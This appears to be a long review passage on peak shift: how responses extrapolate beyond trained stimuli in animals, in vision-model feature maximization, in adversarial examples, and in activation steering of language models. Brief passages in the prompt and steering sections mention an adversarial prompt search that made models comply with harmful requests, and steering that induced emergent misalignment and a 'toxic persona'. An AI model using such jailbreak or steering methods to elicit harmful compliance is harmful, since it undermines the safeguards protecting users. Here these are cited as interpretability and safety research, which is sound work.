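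Some findings are harder to explain. *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* reports that rats trained with a black panel 50 centimeters wide responded more strongly to one 100 centimeters wide. If we treat the wide panel as the narrow one plus an extra piece, it's unclear why the extra piece should strengthen the response, since it had never been paired with reward. The overlap score doesn't explain the stronger response either if each stretch of the panel excites its own cells, because cells that the training panel didn't affect add nothing to the score.

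The response to duration can take a different shape from the response to loudness, even though duration might also seem to be an amount. In *A Step-Function in Pigeons' Temporal Generalization in the Peak Shift Task*, Spetch and Cheng (1998) trained pigeons with signals of 2.52 and 5.67 seconds, only one of which led to food. As the title indicates, the response to other durations followed a step instead of a peak.

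Some response curves that rise throughout the tested range turn out to peak beyond it, so a rising curve describes only the range tested. In an experiment with twelve pigeons, one brightness brought food and another did not, and all twelve birds responded most to a brightness beyond the rewarded one. Six birds saw only three values in that region, and for two of them the response was still rising at the last value. The other six saw a wider range, and all of their responses came back down. This is consistent with the review, which says only that intensity curves are "often" monotonic (moving in one direction throughout). Ghirlanda and Enquist attribute such reversals to the animal's other experiences.

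### Is a supernormal egg a case of peak shift?

In their review, Ghirlanda and Enquist find no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. In their network model the two are the same, since a supernormal stimulus is any stimulus that scores higher than the rewarded one, and evolution and learning are different ways of setting the weights. On this view, a gull's preference for an unnaturally colored egg is a peak shift, with the gull's own egg as the positive stimulus and the nest floor as the negative one. A preference for ever brighter eggs is an example of the intensity pattern.

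Zebra finches provide a natural example of peak shift, learned without arranged training. Young males learn what a female looks like from their parents. Vos found in 1995 that they later prefer a bill color shifted from their mother's in the direction away from their father's. The father acts as the unrewarded stimulus.

The finches are a stronger example than the eggs because there is independent evidence of what the young birds saw. When an inherited preference has a displaced peak, a biologist can usually think of something on the other side that might have been the negative stimulus. For the eggs, it could be the nest floor, stones or the eggs of other species, and each would predict a different displacement. The review's finding that the curves have similar shapes in both kinds of behavior is stronger evidence for a common mechanism.

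### Bumblebees that look optimistic

The review *Making Decisions under Ambiguity* warns that peak shift may also influence the results of judgement-bias tests, which researchers use to measure animals' moods. In these tests, an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and another doesn't, has a pleasant or unpleasant experience, and then meets an ambiguous stimulus that falls between the first two. Researchers call the animal optimistic if it responds to the ambiguous stimulus as if it signals a reward.

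*Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (Strang and Muth, 2023) examined this possibility by testing bumblebees with colors on both sides of the rewarded one. The experiment used six colors, A to F, running from green towards blue. Flowers of color C held sugar water and flowers of color F held plain water. Once the bees had learned the difference, half of them received a drop of sugar water stronger than any they had found in the flowers. Each bee then faced 24 unrewarded flowers, four of each color, and the experimenters recorded its first 20 choices.

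Bees that had received the drop of sugar chose D, which lies between the two training colors, more often than the control bees did. Both groups responded about equally to C and F. The treated bees also tended to visit B, on the far side of the rewarded color, less often than the control bees. The control bees had visited B as often as C, a weak form of peak shift that the sugar seemed to reduce. The sugar may therefore have shifted the whole response curve back towards the rewarded color, rather than making the bees more optimistic about ambiguous colors, as a standard test without B would have suggested.

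Two further experiments tested this explanation. In one, bees learned only about the rewarded color, which should prevent peak shift. In the other, the two training colors were closer together. When peak shift disappeared, so did the difference between treated and control bees. That fits the explanation, but each group had only about 16 bees, so the experiments could have missed a small difference. The reduction in visits to B in the original experiment was also a strong trend rather than a clear result. The experiments at least show that a pleasant event can change which stimulus an animal prefers without changing its response to the ones it was trained on.

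### People who find a rule

Peak shift is harder to produce in people. After learning to sort two similar stimuli into categories, people usually sort the most extreme stimuli best, even those least like anything they have seen. This is probably because they have worked out a rule, such as "the darker ones belong in the first category", which is easiest to apply at the extremes. Such a rule describes a difference between stimuli and doesn't refer to where the training examples were.

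Livesey and McLaren (2009) trained volunteers to tell apart two shades of green and then tested them on a wider range. Their responses showed peak shift at first, but as testing went on, the pattern changed to a steady rise towards the extremes of the range. In a second experiment, this change occurred only in people who had not noticed during training how the two shades differed. Those who had noticed showed the steady rise from the start.

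In *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, Lee and Livesey (2018) tested whether making a rule less useful could bring peak shift back. They showed people displays of nine colored circles. In training, one category had slightly bluer and larger circles and the other slightly greener and smaller ones, and they told each person to attend to either color or size. At test, one group could use a rule about that feature on every trial, while for the other group the feature was informative on only half the trials.

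People who could always use their rule showed the steady rise, and the other group showed peak shift. Within the second group, responses rose towards the extremes after a trial where the rule had applied, but peaked and then fell after a trial where it had not. Lee and Livesey conclude that people learn the features of the stimuli alongside the rule and rely on those features instead when the rule stops helping.

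Lee and Livesey acknowledge that a steady rise doesn't prove that someone is using a rule. The difference between two very broad bell curves could also rise steadily if it peaked beyond the last stimulus in the test. But the breadth of a learned curve should not change from one trial to the next, so the switching in Lee and Livesey's second group is easier to explain if people had two ways of responding.

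Averaging across people can also create a peak shift that no individual shows. *Peak shift and rules in human generalization* (2018) examined whether a shifted peak might come from mixing people who follow different rules. Suppose some people respond most to colors similar to the rewarded one, while others respond more the bluer a color is. Averaging the first group's peak with the second group's rising line gives a peak shifted towards blue. In two experiments, one on judging causes and one on learned fear, the rules people reported closely matched their individual response curves. Averaging can't fully explain peak shift in animals, though, because each of Weiss and colleagues' pigeons showed the shift.

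### Preferences that drive ornaments

Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, distinguish three outcomes of discrimination learning. In peak shift, the animal responds most strongly to a stimulus more extreme than the rewarded one. In an area shift, the response still peaks at the rewarded stimulus, but the animal accepts exaggerated versions more readily than reduced ones. In an open-ended preference, the response does not decrease within the range considered. Biologists who study mate choice need to know which shape a preference has, because it affects how far an ornament can evolve.

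The definition of an open-ended preference allows for a peak outside that range, as the pigeons tested on brightness show. Area shift and peak shift can also be hard to distinguish. Strang and Muth's control bees visited B and C equally often, so their preference was somewhere between an area shift and a full peak shift. The distinction matters for an optimizer because, if it can choose freely, it returns the familiar stimulus under an area shift and a new one under a peak shift, even when the two curves are nearly identical.

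Biases like these can drive the evolution of signals, as may have happened with gull bills. Lindsay and colleagues suggest treating such biases as the default explanation in sexual selection, before assuming that an ornament advertises good genes or evolved together with the preference for it.

Even a bounded shift in preference could greatly exaggerate an ornament over many generations if each generation learns afresh. Suppose that males prefer bills slightly redder than their mothers' and that daughters inherit the redder bills. The next generation of males then learns from redder mothers and prefers bills that are redder still. Bills could keep getting redder as long as the fathers' bills stayed less red and the color did the females little harm, even though no male ever preferred a bill much redder than his mother's.

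## Images that maximize a unit in a vision model or a brain

Hanson had to choose his test colors in advance, so he would have missed a more effective color outside his list. Researchers who study artificial networks can instead measure how strongly a unit responds to an image, work out which small change would strengthen the response, make that change and repeat. This is called feature maximization, and its goal is to find the input that most activates a chosen unit or direction in a network.

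Most of this work uses vision models, whose units respond to things like edges, dog snouts or goldfish. These units represent features of an image, not how good it is, but the same search works on any number that a network computes. One advantage of vision is that researchers have a good idea of where the ordinary range ends, because they can compare an optimized image with more than a million photographs.

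### Climbing from noise

Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, writes the goal as finding the image x* for which

x* = argmax f(x)

Here x is the list of pixel values, f(x) is the unit's activation, and "argmax" means the x that makes f(x) largest. Gradient ascent adjusts the pixels to increase f(x), usually starting from random noise and taking hundreds or thousands of steps.

*Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) reports that, without restraint, the search tends to produce high-frequency noise (speckle in which neighboring pixels differ sharply) and images with no consistent overall structure. A unit whose input is only four pixels in a row can show why. Suppose it multiplies their brightnesses by 0.5, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.3 and adds the results. In photographs, neighboring pixels usually have almost the same brightness. On a uniform patch of brightness b, the unit's activation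 is 0.4b, the same as if all four weights were 0.1, so training on smooth patches can't distinguish the two sets of weights.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the search sets the first and third pixels to 1 and the others to 0. These stripes give an activation of 1.0, while the brightest uniform patch gives only 0.4. If the weights were equal, the uniform patch would be the best image.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the activation. *SALVE* (2025) subtracts two, one for large pixel values and one for total variation, the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels. The stripes have a total variation of 3. With a penalty of 0.4 per unit of variation, they score 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the uniform white patch has the highest score, 0.4. This patch looks like part of a photograph, but the unit's activation is 60% below its maximum.

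Moving the image around during the search also helps, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops activating the unit when it shifts. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* combines this with random noise that fades over 2,048 steps, so large shapes form before details. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses a filter to weaken the fine-grained part of the gradient. Unlike a penalty, the filter leaves the objective's peaks where they are and only makes the search more likely to reach a smooth one.

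The images can still be extreme. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) compared the best synthetic images of the time with photographs and found that the synthetic ones almost always produced about ten times the activation. The experimenters could match the two activation levels by stopping the search for synthetic images early.

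A stricter way to constrain the search is to use an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The search then adjusts the code instead of the pixels, so it can only find pictures the generator can make. This makes the results easier to recognize but harder to interpret. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, point out that a face in the result may come from the generator, which has learned to draw faces, rather than from the unit.

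### XDream and the best of 1.4 million photographs

Nobody can compute the gradient of a living neuron's response, because nobody knows all its connections. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) therefore tested XDream, which needs only the strength of the response to each picture. In every round, an image generator produces 20 pictures from 20 codes. A genetic algorithm favors the codes whose pictures produced the strongest responses, mixes pairs of them and changes some of their numbers at random to make the next 20. A run of 500 rounds tests 10,000 pictures, which is near the upper limit for an experiment on a real neuron.

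Xiao and Kreiman used about 100 units from each of four layers in seven vision networks as stand-ins for neurons. This let them measure every unit's response to all 1,431,167 photographs in ImageNet, a standard research collection, which would be impossible with an animal. Six of the seven networks were trained on ImageNet, so for their units, the strongest response to any photograph is close to the top of the range reached in training.

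One unit had learned to detect goldfish. Its highest activation for 10,000 random photographs was 30.67. The highest for the whole collection was 40.55, produced by a picture of a goldfish. XDream's image produced an activation of 72.42, 1.79 times the highest for any photograph.

This ratio was above 1 in the vast majority of units, and in every network it was higher in the late layers than in the early or output layers. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested the gains layer by layer and found them significant in all but two of the 28 layers, both of them early. A likely reason is that early units respond to simple features such as edges, and a collection of 1.4 million photographs already contains nearly ideal edges. Late units respond to combinations of features, and the ideal combination may not appear in any photograph.

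An optimized image can strengthen some of an object's cues without showing the object, as the red rod does for gull chicks. For a unit that detects loudspeakers, the photograph that activates it most shows a loudspeaker, while the optimized image has features reminiscent of loudspeakers but no realistic object.

The goldfish unit's activation stopped rising after about 300 rounds, possibly because the search had found the unit's maximum. In later layers, though, a search that started from the best photographs reached slightly higher activations than one that started from random codes, so XDream does not always find the maximum. Searches from different random starts ended at similar activations, usually within 10% of each other, but with different pictures. In the two latest layers tested this way, pictures halfway between two such results gave lower activations than either, which suggests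 that a unit can have several separate peaks and that the extreme image an optimizer finds depends on where it starts.

The generator helped increase activation as well as improve the images' appearance. When XDream varied raw pixels instead of the generator's codes, it did poorly in most layers, because trial and error can't cover that many pixels. Restricting the images lowers the activation reached only if the search is good enough to find better images that the restriction rules out.

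### Showing the images to living neurons

An image that maximizes a unit in a model might do so only because of the model's mistakes. In 2019 two groups tested this on animals. Walker and colleagues studied the primary visual cortex of mice, and Bashivan and colleagues studied area V4, a middle stage of visual processing, in macaques. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review, describes the procedure, which was roughly the same in both studies. Each group recorded how neurons responded to natural images, trained a network to predict those responses, found an image that maximized the prediction for a chosen neuron, and showed it to the animal. According to the review, the real responses matched the predicted firing rates.

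*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes a dataset that appears to come from Bashivan's experiment. Three macaques saw 640 natural-looking grayscale images, as well as synthetic patterns designed to strongly activate single recording sites. The researchers showed each image 31 to 51 times and averaged the responses, so a high value is unlikely to reflect a chance burst of firing. The mouse method is still in use. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* applies it to thousands of neurons in mice that had seen 5,100 natural images.

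These experiments matter for extrapolation because a prediction that holds for an extreme image can't be just an artifact of the model, since the neuron itself responds strongly to something it may never have encountered.

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used living macaques to measure how much is lost by searching only among realistic images. For each neural site, they ran two searches in parallel, both guided by the firing rate. One used DeePSim, a flexible generator whose pictures usually look like textures, and the other used BigGAN, which produces photorealistic pictures of objects. They counted a search as successful if the highest firing rate it reached was clearly above its starting level.

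| Brain area | Successes with textures | Successes with realistic objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (early) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (middle) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex (late) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In V4, even when both searches succeeded, the final realistic images evoked about 13% less activity than the final textures. In the late area, the two evoked about the same activity. In artificial networks, however, textures produced higher activations in every layer that Wang and Ponce tested, including the layer that classifies the object, although the gap was smaller near the end of the network.

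They also measured how the response changed around the final image of each realistic search, by altering that image step by step along 10 to 20 independent directions. After searches that had raised firing strongly, 52% of the response curves that varied clearly were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps that rose or fell throughout. After weaker searches, 25% were bells and 36% were ramps. A neuron can therefore seem to prefer ever more of something because the experimenter has not reached its peak, just as the pigeons' response to brightness reversed only when they saw a wider range. These curves cover only images that BigGAN can generate, so they are not evidence about responses to other images.

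### Four times as strong as a face photograph

TRIBE v2 is a network that uses the internal activations of a separate video model to predict brain activity recorded by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Bladon and Bent used gradient ascent to find still images that maximize TRIBE v2's predicted activity in seven visual areas, including the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects.

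Their score was the average predicted activity in the target area, minus the average over the rest of the cortex, minus a small penalty against fine-grained texture. When they didn't subtract the average over the rest of the cortex, the search tended to find images that drove many areas at once. They ran the search for 3,000 steps from five starting points and got face-like images every time, with eyes, noses and mouths in varying arrangements. For the area that responds to motion, the search produced streaks resembling a long-exposure photograph, even though the images were still.

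| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The optimized image scores about four times as high as the photograph. The search found an image that activates the model's face-related directions more strongly than photographs can, but Bladon and Bent warn that this doesn't mean the model treats it as a face in any everyday sense. Anyone who uses such images to infer what a brain area "really encodes" risks mistaking quirks of the model for facts about the brain. Bladon and Bent included one photograph and one drawing only to give a sense of scale.

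The factor of four also depends on where zero lies, which in this model is average activity rather than no activity. Measured from the level for random noise, the optimized image scores 3.6 times as high as the photograph. The factor also isn't comparable with XDream's 1.79, because XDream's images were compared with the best of 1.4 million photographs. Nobody showed the optimized face to a person in a scanner, so the result is a prediction of brain activity.

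A high score can come partly from texture. When Bladon and Bent allowed color, the search reached almost the same activity, 0.343, but covered the face with fine pink and teal patterns. They trust the grayscale score more because less of it seems to come from such patterns. The image with the highest activity was also not clearly the most face-like, and they recommend choosing examples by eye. That may be reasonable for studying the brain, but an optimizer can use that judgment only if someone first turns it into a score.

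### Prompts instead of pictures

Text is harder to optimize because it has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. A prompt contains one token or another, with nothing in between. Evolutionary prompt optimization, which Ben Thompson and Michael Sklar published, uses the gradient only to suggest promising replacements. The program tries many of them, runs the model on each new prompt and keeps the best. Its score is

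activation − w × (how improbable the model finds the prompt)

The second term is a fluency penalty, which plays the same role as the penalty on speckle in images. The larger w is, the more the search favors readable text over high activation. The program keeps the best prompt for each of several values of w, which shows how much activation must drop to reach a given level of readability.

The targets are usually directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations into many directions, each active only occasionally. One direction in GPT-2, an early language model, responds to text about legalizing drugs. In a 2024 experiment, the search produced a mostly readable prompt that activated this direction more strongly than anything in about 3 million tokens of ordinary text. In a different model, some of the strongest prompts for a direction that responds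 to the word "quite" just repeated that word many times.

The experimenters found it harder to activate two directions, the legalization direction and one for Wonder Woman, on a single token. They succeeded only when they gave fluency almost no weight, and even then neither activation was as high as it could get on its own. An earlier method for finding prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests had no fluency penalty and usually produced strings of seemingly random tokens.

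### Errors or unfamiliar features

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers can find one by gradient ascent, starting from a photograph instead of noise and staying close to it. The altered photograph may still look like a dog to people but strongly activate the unit for cats. One explanation is that the network has made an error, but Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that it has detected a real pattern that people don't see.

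They called such patterns non-robust features, meaning that the patterns help predict what is in ordinary images but can be reversed by a tiny change. Their best-known evidence came from training a new network only on altered images whose labels looked wrong to a person. For example, a picture of a dog that had been altered to push a network toward "cat" was labeled "cat". The new network still learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained information that is also present in images of real cats.

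*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers an explanation between the two. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature slightly changes the reading for others. The network can use a threshold to ignore these small changes as long as few features are active at once.

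An attacker can make many small disturbances add up. Suppose the "cat" direction overlaps with 50 unrelated directions by 0.1 each, and a "cat" reading below 0.3 has no effect on the network's output. Changing the cat feature alone by 0.1 then does nothing. But also changing the other 50 features by 0.1 each, with signs chosen to raise the reading, adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 and brings it to 0.6. An ordinary image with three of these features fully active would reach 0.3 at most. This would explain why adversarial changes look like noise, since they combine small amounts of many features that share only their overlap with the target.

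Gorton and Lewis studied small networks that represent 100 features with only 20 units, an arrangement called superposition. They could control the amount of superposition by changing how rarely each feature occurred, and networks with more of it were generally easier to fool. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from inputs altered to fool it, labeled with the correct answers, reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In ResNet18, a widely used vision model, they could test only whether robust versions had less superposition, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and think it may be the main one.

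This account is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' result, because the interfering directions belong to features that are useful elsewhere. Researchers still disagree about whether the pattern that activates the cat unit is evidence of a cat. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, it is evidence that people can't see. If the activation comes only from interference, the features in the pattern are real, but the network wrongly treats them as evidence of a cat.

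In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two accounts. In a small network with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones at every setting. At two of those settings, ordinary training kept all 100. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces packing by discarding non-robust features. But the experiment's design nearly guarantees this result. The weak features never exceeded 0.2, while at these settings an attack could move the whole input by roughly 1, enough to swamp any of them. The network also had to reproduce its input rather than classify it, so the weak features weren't predictive clues in Ilyas's sense.

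Robust networks also give more recognizable images. Evans shows images that maximize the "dog", "bird" and "insect" outputs of one such network, and they resemble the animals, although the network had learned only to tell animals apart. Besides making a network harder to fool, robust training seems to bring its maxima closer to what people would call a good example.

Some evidence from living neurons suggests that the unfamiliar images contain real features. The two searches in Wang and Ponce's experiment often produced pictures that looked different overall but shared a local detail. At one site, both ended with an orange-red patch in the same place. Maps of which parts of the image mattered were only modestly more alike for two searches on the same site than for searches on different sites (median correlations of 0.13 and 0.004).

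*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compared the activations that maximized images and photographs cause in Inception-V1, an ordinary image classifier. In the first two-thirds of the network, the activations for photographs of a class were about as different from those for that class's maximized image as from those for photographs of other things. They became more similar to those for the maximized image only in the last third. This is a reason for caution about artificial networks, because an image can maximize a unit through processing that differs greatly from the processing of photographs.

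They also built networks in which the image that maximizes a unit is unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs, and no test on ordinary photographs would have revealed this. One design includes a detector that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during the search for a maximizing image. A unit in this network responds to feathers in photographs, but the image that maximizes it shows a donut. Applying this design to the whole output layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second design, all 512 units in a layer had almost the same maximizing image, and accuracy did not change.

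### What carries over to value

The designs by Geirhos and colleagues are deliberate tricks, but a value signal can also be accurate on familiar cases and have a bad maximum without anyone intending it, as the fitted curve that was exact only up to 10 did. A strange maximum also isn't evidence that a value signal is unreliable on ordinary inputs. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, knowing the highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them isn't enough to tell whether a new image's activation will be nearer the highest or the lowest.

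Images can also drift toward noise when the target is a learned reward score, which is closer to value. *CARINOX* (2025) improves generated pictures by adjusting the generator's starting noise to raise such scores. Without a restraint on the size of that noise, the pictures gradually filled with speckle, oversaturated colors and other artifacts, even where they partly matched the request. Adding the restraint kept them realistic, and they still matched the request better as the search went on. Moderate optimization of a learned score can therefore improve the result if something keeps the search near the generator's usual range.

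*Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* synthesizes images to maximize the predicted response of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and more closely related to value than the visual cortex is. The amygdala responds to threats as well as rewards, so even its response isn't a clean measure of how good something is. Researchers have also optimized images directly for what a language model prefers.

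A feature detector, such as one for goldfish, only has to separate goldfish from everything else. Its training never requires it to judge which of two goldfish is better, so it makes no ranking error if it scores a poor picture above every real goldfish. A value signal is meant to rank options, so it has failed if it ranks a bad extreme state above every familiar one.

None of these experiments shows a system seeking out the input that maximizes its own response. Even Wang and Ponce's monkeys only had to hold their gaze steady while an algorithm chose the pictures, so the recordings don't show whether a monkey would choose to look at the picture that activates one of its neurons most strongly.

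## Adding ever larger steering vectors to a language model

An optimized image can only put a network into states that some image causes. Steering changes the internal state directly, so it can also produce states that no input causes. The experimenter adds a direction, called the steering vector, to that state after multiplying it by a number called the steering strength.

Steering requires no search. Researchers increase the size of the steering vector and keep everything else the same, so they can easily follow a signal beyond its training range and see where it stops working.

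### From contrasting examples to a vector

The usual recipe starts with two sets of text that differ in the trait of interest. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give code safety as an example, with one set of safe prompts and one of malicious prompts. The experimenter runs both sets through the model, records the state at one layer for each prompt, averages each set and subtracts:

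v = (average state for safe prompts) − (average state for malicious prompts)

Features that the two sets share, such as being about code, cancel out. Accidental differences stay in, so if the malicious prompts happen to be longer, v also points partly toward brevity. On a new prompt, each state h at that layer then becomes

h + αv

where α is the strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

Steering strengths from different papers are hard to compare because papers measure strength in different ways. Suppose the two averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1), so their difference v is (3, 4), which has length 5. Adding v to the state (3, 1) gives (6, 5). The strength of that step is 1 if we count copies of v, 5 if we first scale v to length one, and about 1.6 if we divide the length of the step by the length of the original state.

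The last number is the most informative because typical lengths differ between layers and between models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the same fixed multiple could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, so its experiments set the strength as a fraction of each state's own length, from 0 to 1.

Researchers introduced steering by addition in 2023, using a vector computed from a single pair of prompts, and a year later averaged over many pairs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trace both this work and a second approach, in which researchers take a feature's direction from a sparse autoencoder and clamp the feature, holding it at a chosen value. Anthropic used this approach in its 2024 experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping makes a feature equally active whatever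 the text is about, while adding αv moves every state by the same amount. Later studies have varied the strength more systematically and measured what goes wrong.

### Why a larger multiple is not simply more of the trait

A language model processes text in a series of blocks. Each block reads the current state, computes something from it and adds the result back. *Angular Steering* (2025) explains that models typically normalize the state before each block reads it, which means rescaling it to a standard length.

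To see the effect, let h and v both have length 1 and stand at right angles, so that the original state contains nothing of the trait. By Pythagoras, the squared length of h + αv is 1 + α². Rescaled to length 1, the state is

(h + αv) / √(1 + α²)

Everything h held about the text so far makes up 1/(1 + α²) of the squared length, and v makes up the rest.

| Strength α | Context's share of squared length | Reading along v | Similarity of two unrelated prompts |
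|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The reading along v is the cosine that Jiang and colleagues recorded for their value axis, and it can't exceed 1. Increasing the steering strength from 3 to 5 raises the cosine by only 0.03 but reduces the context's component from 0.32 to 0.20.

The last column gives the cosine between the steered states of two prompts whose original states are orthogonal to each other and to v. The cosine rises from 0 without steering to 0.96 at strength 5, where later blocks receive almost the same input for both prompts.

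A block's output can't keep growing with the steering strength α, because the block's input has a fixed length. When α is large enough, the scaled steering vector αv outweighs everything that later blocks add, and the final state is nearly the same for every prompt. The model then predicts nearly the same next word whatever came before, which would explain why heavily steered models repeat themselves.

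Real models rescale the vector to a length other than 1 and multiply each activation by a learned weight, and h is rarely at an exact right angle to v. These details change the numbers in the table, but v still dominates the result when a large enough multiple of it is added.

The derivation also leaves out the effect of the state's length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares ordinary addition with a version that shrinks the steered state back to its original length. Both versions leave the state pointing in the same direction, so they would be equivalent if later blocks responded only to direction. At high strengths, however, shrinking the state often did more damage to both the predictability of the text and scores on a general-knowledge test, possibly because each block adds its output to the unnormalized state, and the same output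 changes the direction of a short state more than that of a long one.

*Angular Steering* rotates the activation instead of adding a vector to it, so the experimenter chooses an angle and the activation's length stays the same. In the example above, adding the vector at strengths of 1, 3 and 5 turns the activation by 45, 72 and 79 degrees, and no strength can turn it by a full 90 degrees.

### How fast coherence fails

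Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered Qwen3.5-27B with vectors built from the difference between the model and a copy fine-tuned on insecure code. The model answered 313 prompts at each steering strength. A judge model scored each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, and answers scoring above 50 passed. All 313 answers passed at strength 1, 63 passed at strength 3, and 4 passed at strength 5.

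These strengths are not on the same scale as those in the table above. Cao and colleagues added unscaled vectors at sixteen layers at once, so their strength of 3 could be a larger or smaller change than adding a vector three times the length of the state.

Coherence can suffer even when the trait comes through well. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering Llama 3.1 8B with prompting it to behave a certain way, across 50 behaviors. Steered answers averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. The averages cover all trials, so they may partly reflect how many trials used strong steering.

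| Behavior | Trait score, steered | Trait score, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior (such as deception) | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types (such as a pirate) | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures (such as Marie Curie) | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting on general dispositions but did much worse when the model had to recall facts about a person. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change how a model speaks but can't supply knowledge that isn't already active. Normalization may also contribute, because a large vector displaces context, including the many specific pieces of information the model needs at once to play Marie Curie.

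Researchers who use steering as a tool usually set a limit on the damage and choose the highest strength within it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) steered GPT-4o along directions from a sparse autoencoder, including one for a "toxic persona". For each direction, they chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They report strength relative to the typical length of activations at the steered layer. A curve that ends at such a limit covers only the usable range, much as some pigeons' brightness curves ended at the last value tested.

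Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, examined how well this kind of limit holds on new questions. The experiment covered seven behaviors in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behavior, Raj chose the steering strength that changed it most while keeping losses on three standard tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then kept that setting fixed and tested it on questions not used to choose it.

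The change in behavior carried over well to new questions, but the damage often exceeded the limit. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5% of the settings both changed the behavior and stayed within the limit on the new questions. That figure rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with 5. The first figure may be low partly because of noise, since 1 point is only 15 answers on a 1,500-question test. Some settings that met both conditions still harmed abilities that the three tests didn't cover. Control vectors that Raj tried, including random ones of the same length, changed the behavior much less, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and isn't just a result of disturbing the model.

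### The region of ordinary states

For a steered model, the relevant training range is the range of internal states, because the prompt may be ordinary. The activation manifold is the region of states that a network produces from ordinary inputs. Later layers have learned to process states in this region, but training did not determine what they do with states outside it.

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* that the length of the state at a given layer barely varies between inputs, with a standard deviation between 2.5% and 7.3% of the average in each of four models. Ordinary states therefore lie close to the surface of a sphere. In the worked example, a strength of 3 makes the state 3.2 times as long, far outside the range seen in training. Dalili and colleagues restore the original length after steering, which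 puts the state back on the sphere but not necessarily in a part of it that ordinary inputs reach.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn the idea of a manifold into a formula, based on two assumptions. The first is that, for inputs the model handles well, the state at each layer very probably lies on or near some low-dimensional region. The second concerns validity, a number between 0 and 1 for how reliably the rest of the model can decode a state. They assume that validity never increases with distance from the region, and that on average it falls as steering gets stronger. For steering in one direction, they propose

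validity(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

where α₀ is the strength at which the steered state meets the region, and L and p control how gradually validity falls on either side of it.

To test the formula, the researchers needed to measure the trait separately from the quality of the text. They took pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite, and calculated the probability the model gave each. The ratio of the two probabilities measures preference for the trait. Their sum measures utility, the model's tendency to give a sensible answer of either kind. Suppose steering lowers the probability of the answer showing the trait from 0.03 to 0.009, and that of its opposite from 0.01 to 0.001. Preference then rises from 3 to 9, while utility falls from 0.04 to 0.01.

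In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference (on a logarithmic scale) first rose linearly with steering strength, then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction. Curves fitted using the formula usually explained more than 95% of the variation.

The close fit is weaker evidence for the manifold than it looks. Each preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, and Xu and colleagues never measured how far the steered states were from the region. The formula also has a special case that needs no manifold. If α₀ is 0, L is 1 and p is one half, validity equals 1/√(1 + α²), the factor by which normalization shrinks the context in the worked example. Both accounts could be right, since a state that is almost all v is also far from ordinary states, but we can't distinguish them from the curves alone. Xu and colleagues caution that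 the assumption of a well-structured region may fail for very large or diverse models.

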